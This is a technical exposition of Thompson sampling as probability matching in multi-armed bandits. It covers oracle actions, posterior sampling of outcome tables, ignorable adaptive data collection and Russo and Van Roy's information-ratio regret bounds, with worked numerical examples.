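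Cai and colleagues compare the two oracles in an appendix on finite and infinite populations. They assume that each arm's outcomes are independent given a latent parameter, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the decision-maker always pulls the arm with the highest true mean, its expected shortfall per round against the best row of the finite table is at most

2 √(2 log |𝒜| / T),

where |𝒜| is the number of arms. The same bound holds the other way round, for the arm with the best row judged by its true mean. The finite version of regret is never smaller than the infinite one, because no row can beat the best row. Cai and colleagues therefore treat the difference between the two as mainly conceptual.

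The bound is loose for the example. With two arms and a horizon of 4 it is about 1.18, which is no limit on rewards between 0 and 1. With uniform priors and no data yet, the exact shortfall is 1/(6(*T* + 1)), or 0.033 at a horizon of 4. At 1,000 rounds it is below 0.0002, while the bound is still 0.074. The exact shortfall shrinks faster because the rows are likely to reverse the order of the rates only when the rates are within about 1/√*T* of each other. The rates are that close with a probability of order 1/√*T*, and a reversal then loses about 1/√*T* per round, so the expected loss is of order 1/*T*. The bound is larger because it must also hold for problems in which the arms are always that close.

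### The clairvoyant oracle

In a long table, no single entry has much influence on a row's average. Suppose the designer instead chooses a clairvoyant oracle, a map that uses only the current column and returns the arm with the best entry there. This oracle succeeds in every round in which at least one arm would succeed. If two arms have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and their outcomes are independent, it succeeds in 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of rounds, while the better arm succeeds in 60%. The extra 20 percentage points come from foreseeing each round's noise, which no real decision-maker can do.

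To do probability matching for this oracle, the decision-maker only has to draw one next outcome for each arm from its predictive distribution and pull the arm with the highest draw. Russo and colleagues warn against mistaking this rule for Thompson sampling. In round 4, the rule pulls arm 2 with probability 7/12. This is the sum of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the chance that arm 2's draw is a success and arm 1's a failure, and 1/4, half the chance of a tie.

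This is also the exact posterior probability that arm 2 is the clairvoyant oracle's action for round 4, given the same tie-break. The sampling is therefore correct, and the problem is the oracle. Its action depends mostly on luck, which the decision-maker simulates with random draws unrelated to the real outcome.

More evidence does not help, as with the rates of 0.6 and 0.4 considered earlier. For any two known rates that differ by Δ, the rule pulls the worse arm with probability (1 − Δ)/2 and so loses Δ(1 − Δ)/2 per round. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, it pulls the worse arm 45% of the time and loses 0.045 per round. Tossing a coin would lose 0.05 per round, so knowing both rates exactly reduces the loss by only a tenth.

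The loss is largest, at 1/8, when the two rates differ by 1/2. For example, if one arm always succeeds and the other succeeds half the time, the rule pulls the worse arm in a quarter of all rounds. The loss disappears when the rates are 0 and 1, because a single outcome then reveals the rate. Cai and colleagues point out that several papers proposed the one-reward rule after testing it on problems with almost no noise in the rewards.

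The rule also ignores everything in a probability model except its forecast for the next outcome, which is the same for the fair coin and the double-faced one. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that good decisions in a broad class of problems, including bandits, require accurate joint predictions of several outcomes. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) scored deep-learning methods on joint predictions of ten labels and found clear differences between them.

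### How averaging removes the noise

Arm 2's next outcome has variance 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Of this, 1/18 comes from uncertainty about the success rate, which more pulls would reduce. The other 1/6 is the noise of the toss itself, which would remain even if the rate were known. Cai and colleagues use the standard names for these, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. An average of *m* imputed outcomes has variance

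1/18 + 1/(6*m*).

The noise shrinks because the tosses are independent once the rate is fixed, so lucky and unlucky outcomes cancel. The first term does not shrink, because all *m* outcomes share one unknown rate. Almost all the uncertainty in a long average therefore comes from not knowing the rate, which exploration can resolve.

This works only because the urn gains a ball after each draw. Without the extra balls, the variance of the average would be 2/(9*m*), so the average would approach 2/3 as *m* grows and the rule would become greedy.

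If the rates are known to be 0.5 and 0.6, the only remaining uncertainty is noise in the outcomes, which averaging quickly reduces. With *T* columns, the difference between the two completed rows' averages has mean 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.7/√*T*. On a fresh table with one column, the worse arm has the higher average 45% of the time, counting half of the ties. With 100 columns this falls to about 8%, and with 500 to less than 0.1%.

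Besides averaging, a penalty can stop an oracle from exploiting luck. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2018) lets a decision-maker see all future rewards but penalizes it for using them. The penalty must average zero for anyone who acts without foresight. One such penalty is the reward minus the arm's true mean, which is the luck in that pull. Suppose the oracle sees that an arm with success rate 0.5 will succeed and an arm with success rate 0.6 will fail. The net reward is 1 − (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 for the first arm and 0 − (0 − 0.6) = 0.6 for the second, so the oracle pulls the second. With this penalty, it always pulls the arm with the highest true mean, and acting as it would on a posterior sample gives ordinary Thompson sampling.

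Other penalties lead to different oracles. In one version, the clairvoyant earns only the estimate that the decision-maker would have after a limited number of further outcomes. If *T* choices remain, the policy simulates *T* − 1 outcomes for each arm, updates the posterior means, and pulls the arm with the highest. In round 4 of the example, the last round, there is nothing to simulate, so the policy compares 1/2 with 2/3 and always pulls arm 2, which is the best last choice. With the same evidence and two choices left, it simulates one outcome per arm. Arm 1's estimate becomes 3/5 or 2/5, and arm 2's becomes 3/4 or 1/2. Arm 1 has the higher estimate only if it succeeds and arm 2 fails, so the policy pulls arm 2 with probability 1 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6. Min and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge to those of Thompson sampling as the number of remaining choices grows, provided that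 no two arms have the same mean.

All of Min and colleagues' policies choose each arm with the posterior probability that an oracle under the given charge would choose it, so how well they perform depends on the charge. Min and colleagues show that, with an ideal charge, matching the oracle gives the best policy possible under the prior. Computing that charge, however, requires the value of playing optimally from every later state of knowledge, which means solving the original problem first.

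## Why the sampled action has the posterior distribution of the oracle action

In round 4 of the example, Thompson sampling with success rates pulls arm 2 with probability 0.70, which is also the posterior probability that arm 2 has the higher rate. The two probabilities match for any outcome table and any oracle map, not just for beta distributions, two arms or rewards of 0 and 1. The proof takes one line, but its premises need more attention because a decision-maker can easily break them by accident.

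### The statement and its proof

Let τ be the true table and τ̂ₜ the completion that the decision-maker draws in round *t*. The completion is a posterior sample, so given the history it has the same distribution as τ. The decision-maker applies the oracle map to it and takes the action Aₜ = A*(τ̂ₜ). Then for every set B of actions,

P(Aₜ ∈ B | Hₜ₋₁) = P(A*(τ) ∈ B | Hₜ₋₁).

To prove it, let G be the set of all tables that the oracle map sends to an action in B. The action A*(τ̂ₜ) lies in B exactly when τ̂ₜ lies in G, and the same goes for τ. Therefore

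P(Aₜ ∈ B | Hₜ₋₁) = P(τ̂ₜ ∈ G | Hₜ₋₁) = P(τ ∈ G | Hₜ₋₁) = P(A*(τ) ∈ B | Hₜ₋₁).

The middle step follows from the definition of a posterior sample. The sampled action and the oracle action are the same function applied to two random quantities that have the same distribution, so the actions have the same distribution too.

In the four-column table, if B contains only arm 2 and ties go to arm 1, then G consists of the completions in which arm 2's row has more successes. Their probabilities add up to 0.67, which is both the chance of pulling arm 2 and the posterior probability that arm 2 is the oracle action.

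Cai and colleagues prove the result one action at a time, for any joint distribution over the table, without assuming exchangeable rounds or independent arms. Mukherjee and colleagues state it for sets of actions, which matters when the actions form a continuum. If a shop can order any quantity of stock, each exact quantity may have probability zero, and the result for single quantities would then be trivial. The result for sets is still informative. For example, the chance that the shop orders between 40 and 60 units equals the posterior probability that the best order lies in that range.

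The oracle map must be measurable, a technical condition that ensures G has a probability whenever B does. Every map satisfies this condition if the table has finitely many possible values.

The proof does not require τ to be a table. It can be the pair of success rates, with an oracle map that returns the arm with the higher rate, and this version gives 0.70. Most of the calculations below use success rates because the answers then do not depend on the horizon or on ties.

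Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, define Thompson sampling as drawing an action from the posterior distribution of the oracle action. They treat drawing a parameter and optimising for it as a convenient way to do this, and Thompson's box of ball bearings is another way.

### Data that the decision-maker chose to collect

The decision-maker chose which entries to observe, partly in response to earlier outcomes, so the observed entries are not a random selection from the table. The posterior needs no correction for this, because the probabilities of past pulls cancel in Bayes' rule, as noted in the proof for the sampler.

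Let πₛ(aₛ | Hₛ₋₁) be the probability with which the policy pulled arm aₛ in round *s*, given the history at that point. If a table τ agrees with the observed entries, the probability of the whole history under that table is the product

π₁(a₁ | H₀) × π₂(a₂ | H₁) × … × πₜ₋₁(aₜ₋₁ | Hₜ₋₂).

If τ disagrees with an observed entry, the probability is zero. The product contains no unobserved entries, so it drops out of Bayes' rule:

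p(τ | Hₜ₋₁) = p(τ) / Σ p(τ′),

where the sum runs over all tables τ′ that agree with the history.

In the example, the decision-maker pulled arms 1, 1 and 2 and saw a success, a failure and a success. Three quite different policies could have produced this record:

| Policy in rounds 1 to 3 | Probability of the pulls, given the outcomes | Probability of the history for rates θ₁, θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
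| Schedule fixed in advance: 1, 1, 2 | 1 | θ₁(1 − θ₁)θ₂ |
| Random first arm, then stay after a success and switch after a failure | 1/2 | θ₁(1 − θ₁)θ₂ / 2 |
| Thompson sampling | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | θ₁(1 − θ₁)θ₂ / 6 |

Rescaling removes the constants, so all three policies lead to the same posteriors, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(2, 1). The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves by induction over the rounds that this holds in general.

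The usual version of the argument combines two assumptions, which *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists separately. The first is that the reward is independent of the past and of the algorithm, given the arm and its reward distribution. The second is that the choice of arm is independent of the reward distributions, given the past and the algorithm. Only the second concerns the decision-maker's conduct. The table version of the proof does not need the first, because the table's entries can have any joint distribution.

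This may seem to conflict with the well-known fact that adaptive sampling biases averages. Suppose someone pulls an arm with success rate 1/2 and pulls it again only if the first pull succeeded. The record is a single failure with probability 1/2, a success and a failure with probability 1/4, and two successes with probability 1/4. The average outcome in these cases is 0, 1/2 and 1, so its expected value is 3/8 instead of 1/2.

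Under a uniform prior, the posterior means for the same three records are 1/3, 1/2 and 3/4. For a fixed rate, the expected posterior mean can also differ from that rate, but the theorem concerns averages over the prior. When the rate is drawn from the uniform prior, the records have probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, so the expected posterior mean is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/2, which equals the prior mean. The expected value of the average recorded outcome is 5/12, which is below the prior mean.

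Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, use the cancellation to analyse 61 experiments by the fashion retailer ASOS, which has not disclosed the rule it used to stop each one. They do not need the rule, because its contribution to the likelihood does not involve the treatment effect. They also show that one can estimate the prior from many such experiments by maximum likelihood as if the retailer had fixed the sample sizes in advance. A popular alternative, which calculates posterior means directly from the distribution of the observed averages, can give biased answers on adaptive data.

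### Ignorable missingness

The cancellation is a case of a general principle about missing data. In 1976 Donald Rubin gave a condition, called missing at random, under which an analyst may ignore the process that made some values missing. It requires that, given the observed values, the probability of the observed pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes it as the weakest simple condition under which ignoring the process still gives correct inferences. Before 1976, analysts commonly assumed that gaps were unrelated to any values, observed or missing. A bandit policy violates that stronger assumption whenever it reacts to outcomes, but it satisfies Rubin's condition.

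*Causal Inference* (2017) connects missing data to actions. Assigning a treatment to a patient determines which of the patient's potential outcomes will be missing, so the assignment rule is the missing-data mechanism.

The history must also be complete, because the posterior can depend on the policy when some rounds are missing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives an example in which the decision-maker remembers only some rounds. Suppose that two websites keep only the record of round 2, in which arm 2 succeeded. Both sites' policies were to pull arm 2 in round 2 only if round 1 brought a success, but the first site pulled arm 2 in round 1 and the second pulled arm 1. At the first site, arm 2 must have succeeded twice, so it has the higher rate with probability 3/4. At the second, each arm has succeeded once, so the probability is 1/2. An analyst who treats the surviving record as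 the whole history gets 2/3, which is wrong for both sites.

### When past choices used private information

Suppose that a predecessor chose the arm in round 3, using information that the current decision-maker does not have. The history looks the same as before, and the sampler still pulls arm 2 with probability 0.70. The correct posterior probability depends on what the predecessor knew:

| How the predecessor chose arm 2 in round 3 | Correct probability that arm 2 has the higher rate |
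|---|---|
| From the history alone, by any rule | 0.70 |
| Saw that arm 1 would fail in round 3, and avoided it | 0.80 |
| Had inside knowledge of which arm has the higher rate, and picked that arm 90% of the time | 0.95 |
| Saw that arm 2 would succeed in round 3 | 0.70 |

In the second line, the pull reveals an extra failure of arm 1, so arm 1's posterior should be Beta(2, 3). Under that posterior, arm 2 has the higher rate with probability 0.80. In the formula, the predecessor's probability of pulling arm 2 is 1 for tables in which arm 1 fails in round 3 and 0 for the others, so it no longer cancels.

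In the third line, the predecessor pulls arm 2 with probability 0.9 if arm 2 has the higher rate and 0.1 otherwise. Given that it pulled arm 2, the two possibilities have weights 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the probability that arm 2 has the higher rate is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. The sampler explores arm 1 in 30% of cases, although the evidence against arm 1 is much stronger than the record indicates.

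The last line is harmless because the decision-maker has now seen the entry that the predecessor saw. Every table that agrees with the history has a success in that entry, so the predecessor would have pulled arm 2 under all of them. If the predecessor had seen a failure and therefore pulled arm 1, the history would not have shown arm 2's failure, and ignoring the rule would have been a mistake. So whether one may ignore the process can depend on which history occurred.

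If the predecessor wrote down the private information, the decision-maker can fix the problem by adding that information to the history, where it is as harmless as any other past outcome. Otherwise the decision-maker has to model how the predecessor chose and keep the corresponding factor in Bayes' rule, as in the third line of the table.

A decision-maker can make the opposite mistake with its own actions. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, consider an agent with a list of possible worlds and a policy suited to each. The agent draws a world according to its current weights and follows the policy for that world. If it then applies Bayes' rule naively, it updates the weights using everything in the record, including its own actions.

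Suppose that world 2, where arm 2 is better, has weight 0.70, but the agent draws world 1 and pulls arm 1. The policy suited to world 2 would never have pulled arm 1, so the naive update gives world 2 a weight of zero before any outcome arrives, and the first draw determines every later pull. The update would be correct if a well-informed predecessor had chosen the arm, but the agent chose it by a random draw that contains no information about the world. Ortega and Braun's rule treats actions as interventions and updates only on the probabilities of the outcomes given the actions.

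### Drawing the missing entries together

Sampling the oracle action from its posterior requires the joint distribution of all the missing entries that affect it. Correct separate forecasts for each entry are not enough.

To see the difference, suppose that the decision-maker simulates *m* new outcomes for each arm after the three real ones and pulls the arm with the higher simulated average, breaking ties with a fair coin. It can draw the *m* outcomes independently, each from the current forecast of 1/2 or 2/3. Or it can draw them from the urns, which gain a ball after each draw. Every single draw has the same distribution under both methods, but the chance of pulling arm 2 differs:

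| Simulated outcomes per arm | Independent draws | Urn draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

With independent draws, the rule becomes greedy as *m* grows, so the amount of exploration depends on an arbitrary choice, the number of draws simulated. The value 0.70 at five draws is a coincidence. With urn draws, more simulation brings the probability closer to the posterior probability.

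Cai and colleagues tested this with ten arms, using the same trained forecasting model for every method. A method that averaged 500 independent draws per arm behaved like a greedy rule and explored too little, while one that drew a single next outcome never stopped exploring. Feeding each simulated outcome back into the model before drawing the next gave better decisions than either.

The pair of coins from earlier, one fair and one with the same unknown face on both sides, shows the same thing in its purest form. *The Neural Testbed* sets out the forecasts for two tosses:

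| | Two heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Double-faced coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the double-faced coin first, keep tossing it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair coin for good.

If the fair coin is replaced with one that lands heads 60% of the time, the simulated averages from many independent draws are about 0.6 for this coin and 0.5 for the double-faced one. The decision-maker therefore never tosses the double-faced coin or learns its face, and gets 6 heads in 10 tosses on average. A draw from the joint distribution instead fills the double-faced coin's row with all heads or all tails. The decision-maker then tosses that coin with probability 1/2 in each round until they have seen its face, and gets about 7.5 heads on average.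 The best possible plan is to toss the double-faced coin first, which gives an average of 7.7.

Wen and colleagues compare two coins. The first lands heads with known probability 2/3 on each toss. The second either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails. The next toss is tails with probability 1/3 for both coins, but the gap between their joint forecasts grows with the number of tosses. The next five tosses are all tails with probability 1/243 for the first coin and 1/3 for the second.

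Entries in different rows may depend on each other as well. Suppose that one arm succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, and that each is equally likely to be the better one. Drawing the two rates separately gives the right distribution for each arm, but half the time the two rates are equal, which is impossible. If ties go to arm 1, the decision-maker pulls arm 1 with probability 3/4, although the posterior probability that arm 1 is better is 1/2. Cai and colleagues' practical algorithm can fill in each row separately because they assume that the arms are independent.

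Wen and colleagues describe a similar effect in film recommendation. A service may suggest two of four films to a viewer of unknown type. One film pleases nearly all viewers of the first type and hardly any of the second, and another does the reverse, so each pleases a random viewer with probability 0.5. The other two appeal moderately to both types, and each pleases a viewer with probability 0.62. A service that ranks the films by their individual probabilities suggests the two moderate films, and the viewer dislikes both more than 10% of the time. If it suggests the other two instead, the viewer will almost certainly like one of them.

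### A fresh draw in every round

The theorem conditions on the current history, which includes the decision-maker's last action. That action carries information about the last completion, so that completion is no longer a posterior sample, even if the new outcome was uninformative.

Suppose the example continues for many rounds. In round 4 the decision-maker draws rates that put arm 1 ahead, which happens with probability 0.30, and pulls arm 1. The pull fails, so arm 1's posterior becomes Beta(2, 3) and the probability that it has the higher rate falls to 0.20. If the decision-maker keeps the old draw, it pulls arm 1 again. After five failures in a row that probability is about 0.07, and after ten it is about 0.03, but the decision-maker still pulls arm 1.

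Counting only the pulls in round 5 would not reveal the mistake of reusing old draws. Among many decision-makers who reach round 4 with the same history, 30% pull arm 1 in round 5 whether they keep their draws or make new ones. But some of those whose arm failed in round 4 switch arms if they make new draws, whereas nobody switches if they keep the old ones. With old draws, the action probabilities in round 5 therefore match the posterior given the history before round 4, but not the posterior given the history before round 5.

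Overwriting the old completion with each new outcome does not solve this, since the remaining imputed entries still reflect the beliefs held before the outcome arrived. Neither does making a new completion from old random numbers. Suppose the decision-maker picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and pulls arm 1 whenever *U* is below the posterior probability that arm 1 is better. With a new *U* in each round, this matches correctly. If it reuses *U*, pulling arm 1 in round 4 shows that *U* is below that round's threshold of 0.30. After the failure, the threshold is 0.20, so the decision-maker pulls arm 1 again with probability 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. After a success, the threshold would be 0.40, and it would certainly pull arm 1 again.

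Russo and Van Roy include the requirement in their definition of a policy. Each action depends on the history and a random quantity for that round, which is independent of the outcomes, the unknown distributions and the random quantities for all other rounds. Some algorithms for problems with states deliberately keep one sample for a whole episode, and for them the match holds at the start of each episode.

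### One oracle map for both tables

The proof applies the same function to the true table and to the completion, and using even slightly different functions can break the match. In the four-column table, if the designer defines the oracle action with ties going to arm 1 but the program sends them to arm 2, the program pulls arm 2 with probability 0.87, while the posterior probability that arm 2 is the oracle action is 0.67. The designer can also break ties at random by treating the coin toss as an extra unknown entry in the table, with the decision-maker tossing its own coin for the completion.

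Taking several completions and combining them is a more tempting error, because it looks like an improvement in accuracy. Suppose that the decision-maker draws three pairs of success rates and pulls the arm that wins at least two of the three comparisons. It pulls arm 2 with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

With 101 draws, the majority vote almost always pulls arm 2. A majority vote over many completions is a different function from the oracle map, and in effect it pulls the arm that is most likely to be the best. Many completions are useful if the decision-maker uses them only to estimate each arm's probability of being the best, and then chooses an arm at random with those probabilities.

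To save computation, Cai and colleagues impute only 500 outcomes per arm in most of their experiments and use the average of those outcomes in place of the average of the whole row. The distribution of the sampled action then only approximates the posterior distribution of the oracle action, but in their news-recommendation task the shortened version had about the same regret as full completion.

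### How often the chosen action is the oracle action

Two random quantities can have the same distribution without being equal, and here they are in fact independent. Russo and Van Roy use this in their analysis. Once we fix the history, the only thing still random about the chosen action is the decision-maker's own randomness, which has no connection with the true table. The joint probabilities in the example are therefore products:

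| | Arm 1 has the higher rate | Arm 2 has the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker pulls arm 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Decision-maker pulls arm 2 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The decision-maker pulls the better arm with probability 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Always pulling arm 2 would be right with probability 0.70. The two cells with 0.21 are the risks that Thompson wanted to make equal in 1935. In general, the chance that the sampled action matches the oracle action is the sum of the squared posterior probabilities that each arm is best, which never exceeds the largest of those probabilities. With ten arms that are equally likely to be best, it is 10%, the same as picking an arm at random. Any advantage of the rule over always pulling the arm most likely to be best must therefore come from the information its pulls provide for later rounds.

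Independence also means that a draw is not evidence. When the decision-maker draws a high rate for arm 2, the probability that arm 2 is better stays at 0.70, and the probability that it succeeds on the next pull stays at 2/3. These probabilities change only when the decision-maker sees the outcome of the pull.

The posterior probabilities depend on the prior. Suppose a second decision-maker sees the same three outcomes but is more sceptical about arm 2 and gives its success rate a Beta(1, 3) prior. After one success, arm 2's posterior is Beta(2, 3), and the probability that arm 2 has the higher rate is 0.37. This decision-maker pulls arm 2 with probability 0.37, while the original decision-maker pulls it with probability 0.70. Each pulls arm 2 with exactly the probability that their own posterior gives to its having the higher rate, although the true rates are the same for both.

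If the rates come from the uniform prior, 0.70 is also a frequency. Among all the problems that produce this history, arm 2 is the better arm in 70%, and the decision-maker pulls it in 70%. If the rates come from another distribution, a decision-maker who uses the uniform prior still pulls arm 2 in 70% of those problems, but arm 2 may be the better arm in far more or far fewer of them.

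## What probability matching guarantees about regret

Thompson sampling sometimes passes over the arm most likely to be best, and the information from its pulls has to make up for that loss by improving later choices. Russo and Van Roy used this tradeoff to bound regret. A decision-maker who matches probabilities can expect a large loss in a round only if they also expect to learn a lot about which arm is best, and the amount they can learn is limited.

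The proof below follows theirs and assumes K arms with rewards between 0 and 1. The decision-maker draws an exact posterior sample in every round, and the oracle action A* is the arm with the best row. All logarithms are natural.

### Regret as a change in prediction

At the start of round *t*, let p(a) be the posterior probability that arm *a* is the oracle action, and let m(a) be that arm's predicted reward in the round. Let m(a | b) be the predicted reward of arm *a* given the same history and the fact that arm *b* is the oracle action.

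With probability p(a) the oracle action is arm *a*, which then earns m(a | a) on average. The oracle therefore expects Σₐ p(a) m(a | a). The decision-maker pulls arm *a* with some probability q(a), and its choice is independent of the true table given the history, so it expects Σₐ q(a) m(a). Matching means that q(a) = p(a), which gives

expected regret in round *t* = Σₐ p(a) [m(a | a) − m(a)].

Only this line uses matching. For any other rule, the regret has an extra term, Σₐ [p(a) − q(a)] m(a), which can stay nonzero even when there is nothing left to learn. For example, if the rates are known to be 0.6 and 0.4, the rule that draws one outcome per arm has an extra term of 0.08 in every round. Under matching, all regret comes from the bracket, which measures how much an arm's predicted reward would rise if we learned that the arm is best.

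In round 4, taking the oracle action to be the arm with the higher success rate, the terms are:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being the better arm | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Predicted reward | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Predicted reward if known to be the better arm | 0.667 | 0.762 |
| Difference | 0.167 | 0.095 |

The expected regret is 0.300 × 0.167 + 0.700 × 0.095 = 0.117.

### From predictions to information

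If the news that an arm is best would change its predicted reward a lot, then seeing the arm's reward must be informative about whether it is best. To make this precise, we measure uncertainty about the oracle action by its entropy,

H(A*) = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a).

Entropy is zero when one arm is certainly the best and reaches its maximum, log K, when all arms are equally likely to be the best. In the example, it is log 2 = 0.693 before the first round and 0.611 in round 4.

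The information gain Iₜ is the amount by which the decision-maker expects this entropy to fall when it sees the outcome of round *t*. It has a second formula in terms of predictions. Let D(a | b) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two forecasts of arm *a*'s outcome, one made by someone who knows that arm *b* is best and one made without that knowledge. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, under the better-informed forecast, and it is zero only if the forecasts agree. Then

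Iₜ = Σₐ Σ_b p(a) p(b) D(a | b).

The weight p(a) is the chance of pulling arm *a*, so matching enters here too.

Pinsker's inequality connects the divergence to rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, two forecasts with divergence D have means that differ by at most √(D/2). The bound on one round then takes four steps:

(expected regret)² = (Σₐ p(a) [m(a | a) − m(a)])²

≤ K Σₐ p(a)² [m(a | a) − m(a)]²

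≤ K Σₐ Σ_b p(a) p(b) [m(a | b) − m(a)]²

≤ (K/2) Σₐ Σ_b p(a) p(b) D(a | b) = (K/2) Iₜ.

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, since the square of a sum of K numbers is at most K times the sum of their squares. The second holds because it adds only the terms with *b* ≠ *a*, which are nonnegative. The last is Pinsker's inequality.

In round 4 the four quantities are 0.0136, 0.0139, 0.0368 and 0.0396, so nearly all of the slack comes from the added terms. These terms describe what pulling one arm reveals when the other arm is best, which counts as information but not as regret. The bound on the regret is √0.0396 = 0.199, while the true regret is 0.117.

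Russo and Van Roy define the information ratio as the squared expected regret divided by the information gain. It is 0.34 in round 4, and the four steps show that it never exceeds K/2, which is 1 for two arms.

### A limited supply of information

The expected information gained about A* in each round equals the expected drop in its entropy. By the chain rule for information, these gains add up over all rounds to the initial entropy H(A*) minus the expected final entropy. Entropy cannot be negative, so the total is at most H(A*), which is at most log K.

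The rest is arithmetic. Total regret is at most the sum of √(K Iₜ/2) over the rounds. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz, this time over rounds, shows that this sum is largest when the information arrives evenly, log K/T in each round. Dividing the total by T gives the regret per round:

Δ ≤ √(K H(A*) / (2T)) ≤ √(K log K / (2T)).

With ten arms, the bound on the loss per round falls from about 0.15 at T = 500 to about 0.015 at T = 50,000, while the bound on the total loss rises from 76 to 759.

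The bound is uninformative for short horizons. With ten arms and ten rounds, it is 1.07 per round, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 1. If the arms' rates are drawn from the uniform prior, choosing arms at random loses about 0.41 per round on average, so the bound guarantees an improvement over random choice only after roughly 70 rounds.

This bound is also higher than the known lower limit on regret. For any number of arms and any horizon, there is a prior under which every policy has a total regret of at least √(KT)/20, which is 0.007 per round with ten arms and 500 rounds. Bubeck and Liu proved in 2013 that Thompson sampling's total regret is at most 14√(KT). Their bound has no logarithm, so it grows at the best possible rate. But because of the factor of 14, it is smaller than the bound with the logarithm only if log K exceeds 392, which would take far more arms than any real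 problem has.

### When one pull is informative about several arms

The factor K/2 allows for problems in which pulling one arm reveals little about the others. Suppose one of ten arms always succeeds and the other nine always fail, with each arm equally likely to be the good one. The only way to find the good arm is to try them one at a time. The first pull has an expected regret of 0.9 and an information gain of 0.325, so the ratio of squared regret to information gain is about 2.5, half the maximum of 5.

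At the other extreme, the decision-maker sees the whole column after each round, including the outcomes of arms it did not pull. The ratio is then at most 1/2 for any number of arms. With ten arms and 500 rounds, the bound falls from 0.152 to 0.048.

In an intermediate case, each arm has *d* known features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The ratio is then at most *d*/2. To prove this, Russo and Van Roy build a K-by-K table with entries √(p(a) p(b)) [m(a | b) − m(a)]. The regret is the sum of the diagonal, and by Pinsker's inequality the information gain is at least twice the sum of the squared entries. The linear structure limits the table's rank to *d*, so the squared diagonal sum is at most *d* times the sum of the squared entries. With 1,000 arms, ten features and 50,000 rounds, the bound on average regret per round is 0.026, compared with 0.26 from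 the general bound.

The decision-maker runs the same rule in all of these cases and does not have to know which one it is in. Its posterior accounts for whatever its model implies about how the arms are related.

### Rounds that differ

Russo and Van Roy stated their result for outcomes drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (2015), in *Bandit Convex Optimization*, showed that essentially the same argument works for any joint distribution over the whole sequence of rounds. Cai and colleagues use this extension to prove the bound for sampled completions of any outcome table.

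The proof does not require the rounds to resemble each other. The regret identity, the two formulas for information and Pinsker's inequality all concern a single round, given its history, and the chain rule for information holds for any random quantities. The proof does require A* to be the same quantity in every round, because the entropy of A* limits the total information gained across rounds. It also requires exact posterior samples, finitely many arms and rewards within a range of width 1.

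However, regret against the best row is a weak standard when the arms change over time. Suppose arm 1 always succeeds in the first half of the rounds and always fails in the second, and arm 2 does the reverse. Both rows average 1/2. Someone who pulls arm 1 throughout has zero regret, but switching at the halfway point would have doubled the reward.

### Arms that prior information rules out

The first form of the bound depends on the entropy of the oracle action, which is at most log K, so the guarantee is better when the decision-maker starts with a good idea of which arm is best. If one of ten arms has a prior probability of 0.91 of being best and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.50 instead of the maximum of 2.30, and the bound for 500 rounds falls from 0.152 to 0.071.

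The factor K remains, though, which is discouraging for a service with thousands of articles to recommend, most of which it could rule out from the headline. Cai and colleagues show that probability matching already avoids most of this problem. In round *t*, the chance of pulling an arm is its posterior probability of being the best. Averaged over histories, that probability equals the prior probability, because a posterior probability is a martingale. The expected number of pulls over T rounds is therefore T times the prior probability, so an arm whose prior probability is below 1/T gets less than one pull on average.

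Let S be the set of arms whose probability of being the best, given the prior information, exceeds 1/T. The set depends on that information, so its size |S| can vary from problem to problem. Cai and colleagues prove that

Δ ≤ (K − E|S|)/T + √(E|S| log K / (2T)).

The proof splits the regret identity into two sums, one over the arms outside S and one over the arms in S. For an arm outside S, the change in predicted reward is at most 1, so the arm adds at most p(a) to the regret of a round and at most 1 over all T rounds. These arms make up the first term. For the arms in S, the earlier argument applies if all the arms outside S are treated as a single value of the oracle action. The Cauchy–Schwarz step then runs over |S| arms instead of K.

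With 1,000 arms, 50,000 rounds and ten arms in S, the original bound is 0.263 and the new bound is 0.020 + 0.026 = 0.046. The algorithm is the same in both cases, and the decision-maker never has to list the arms to exclude.

The same mechanism is dangerous if the prior information is misleading, because an arm that is never pulled produces no evidence that it is good. The penalty for a wrong model also applies to learned sequence models.

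### An average over problems

All these bounds limit Bayesian regret, so a particular problem can turn out much worse. Suppose that arm 1 is known to succeed half the time. Arm 2 always succeeds with prior probability 1/1,000, and otherwise always fails, so one pull settles which. The decision-maker pulls arm 2 with probability 1/1,000 in each round until it has tried it once. Over 500 rounds the regret per round is:

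| | Prior probability | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 always fails | 0.999 | 0.0004 |
| Arm 2 always succeeds | 0.001 | 0.39 |
| Average over the prior | | 0.0008 |

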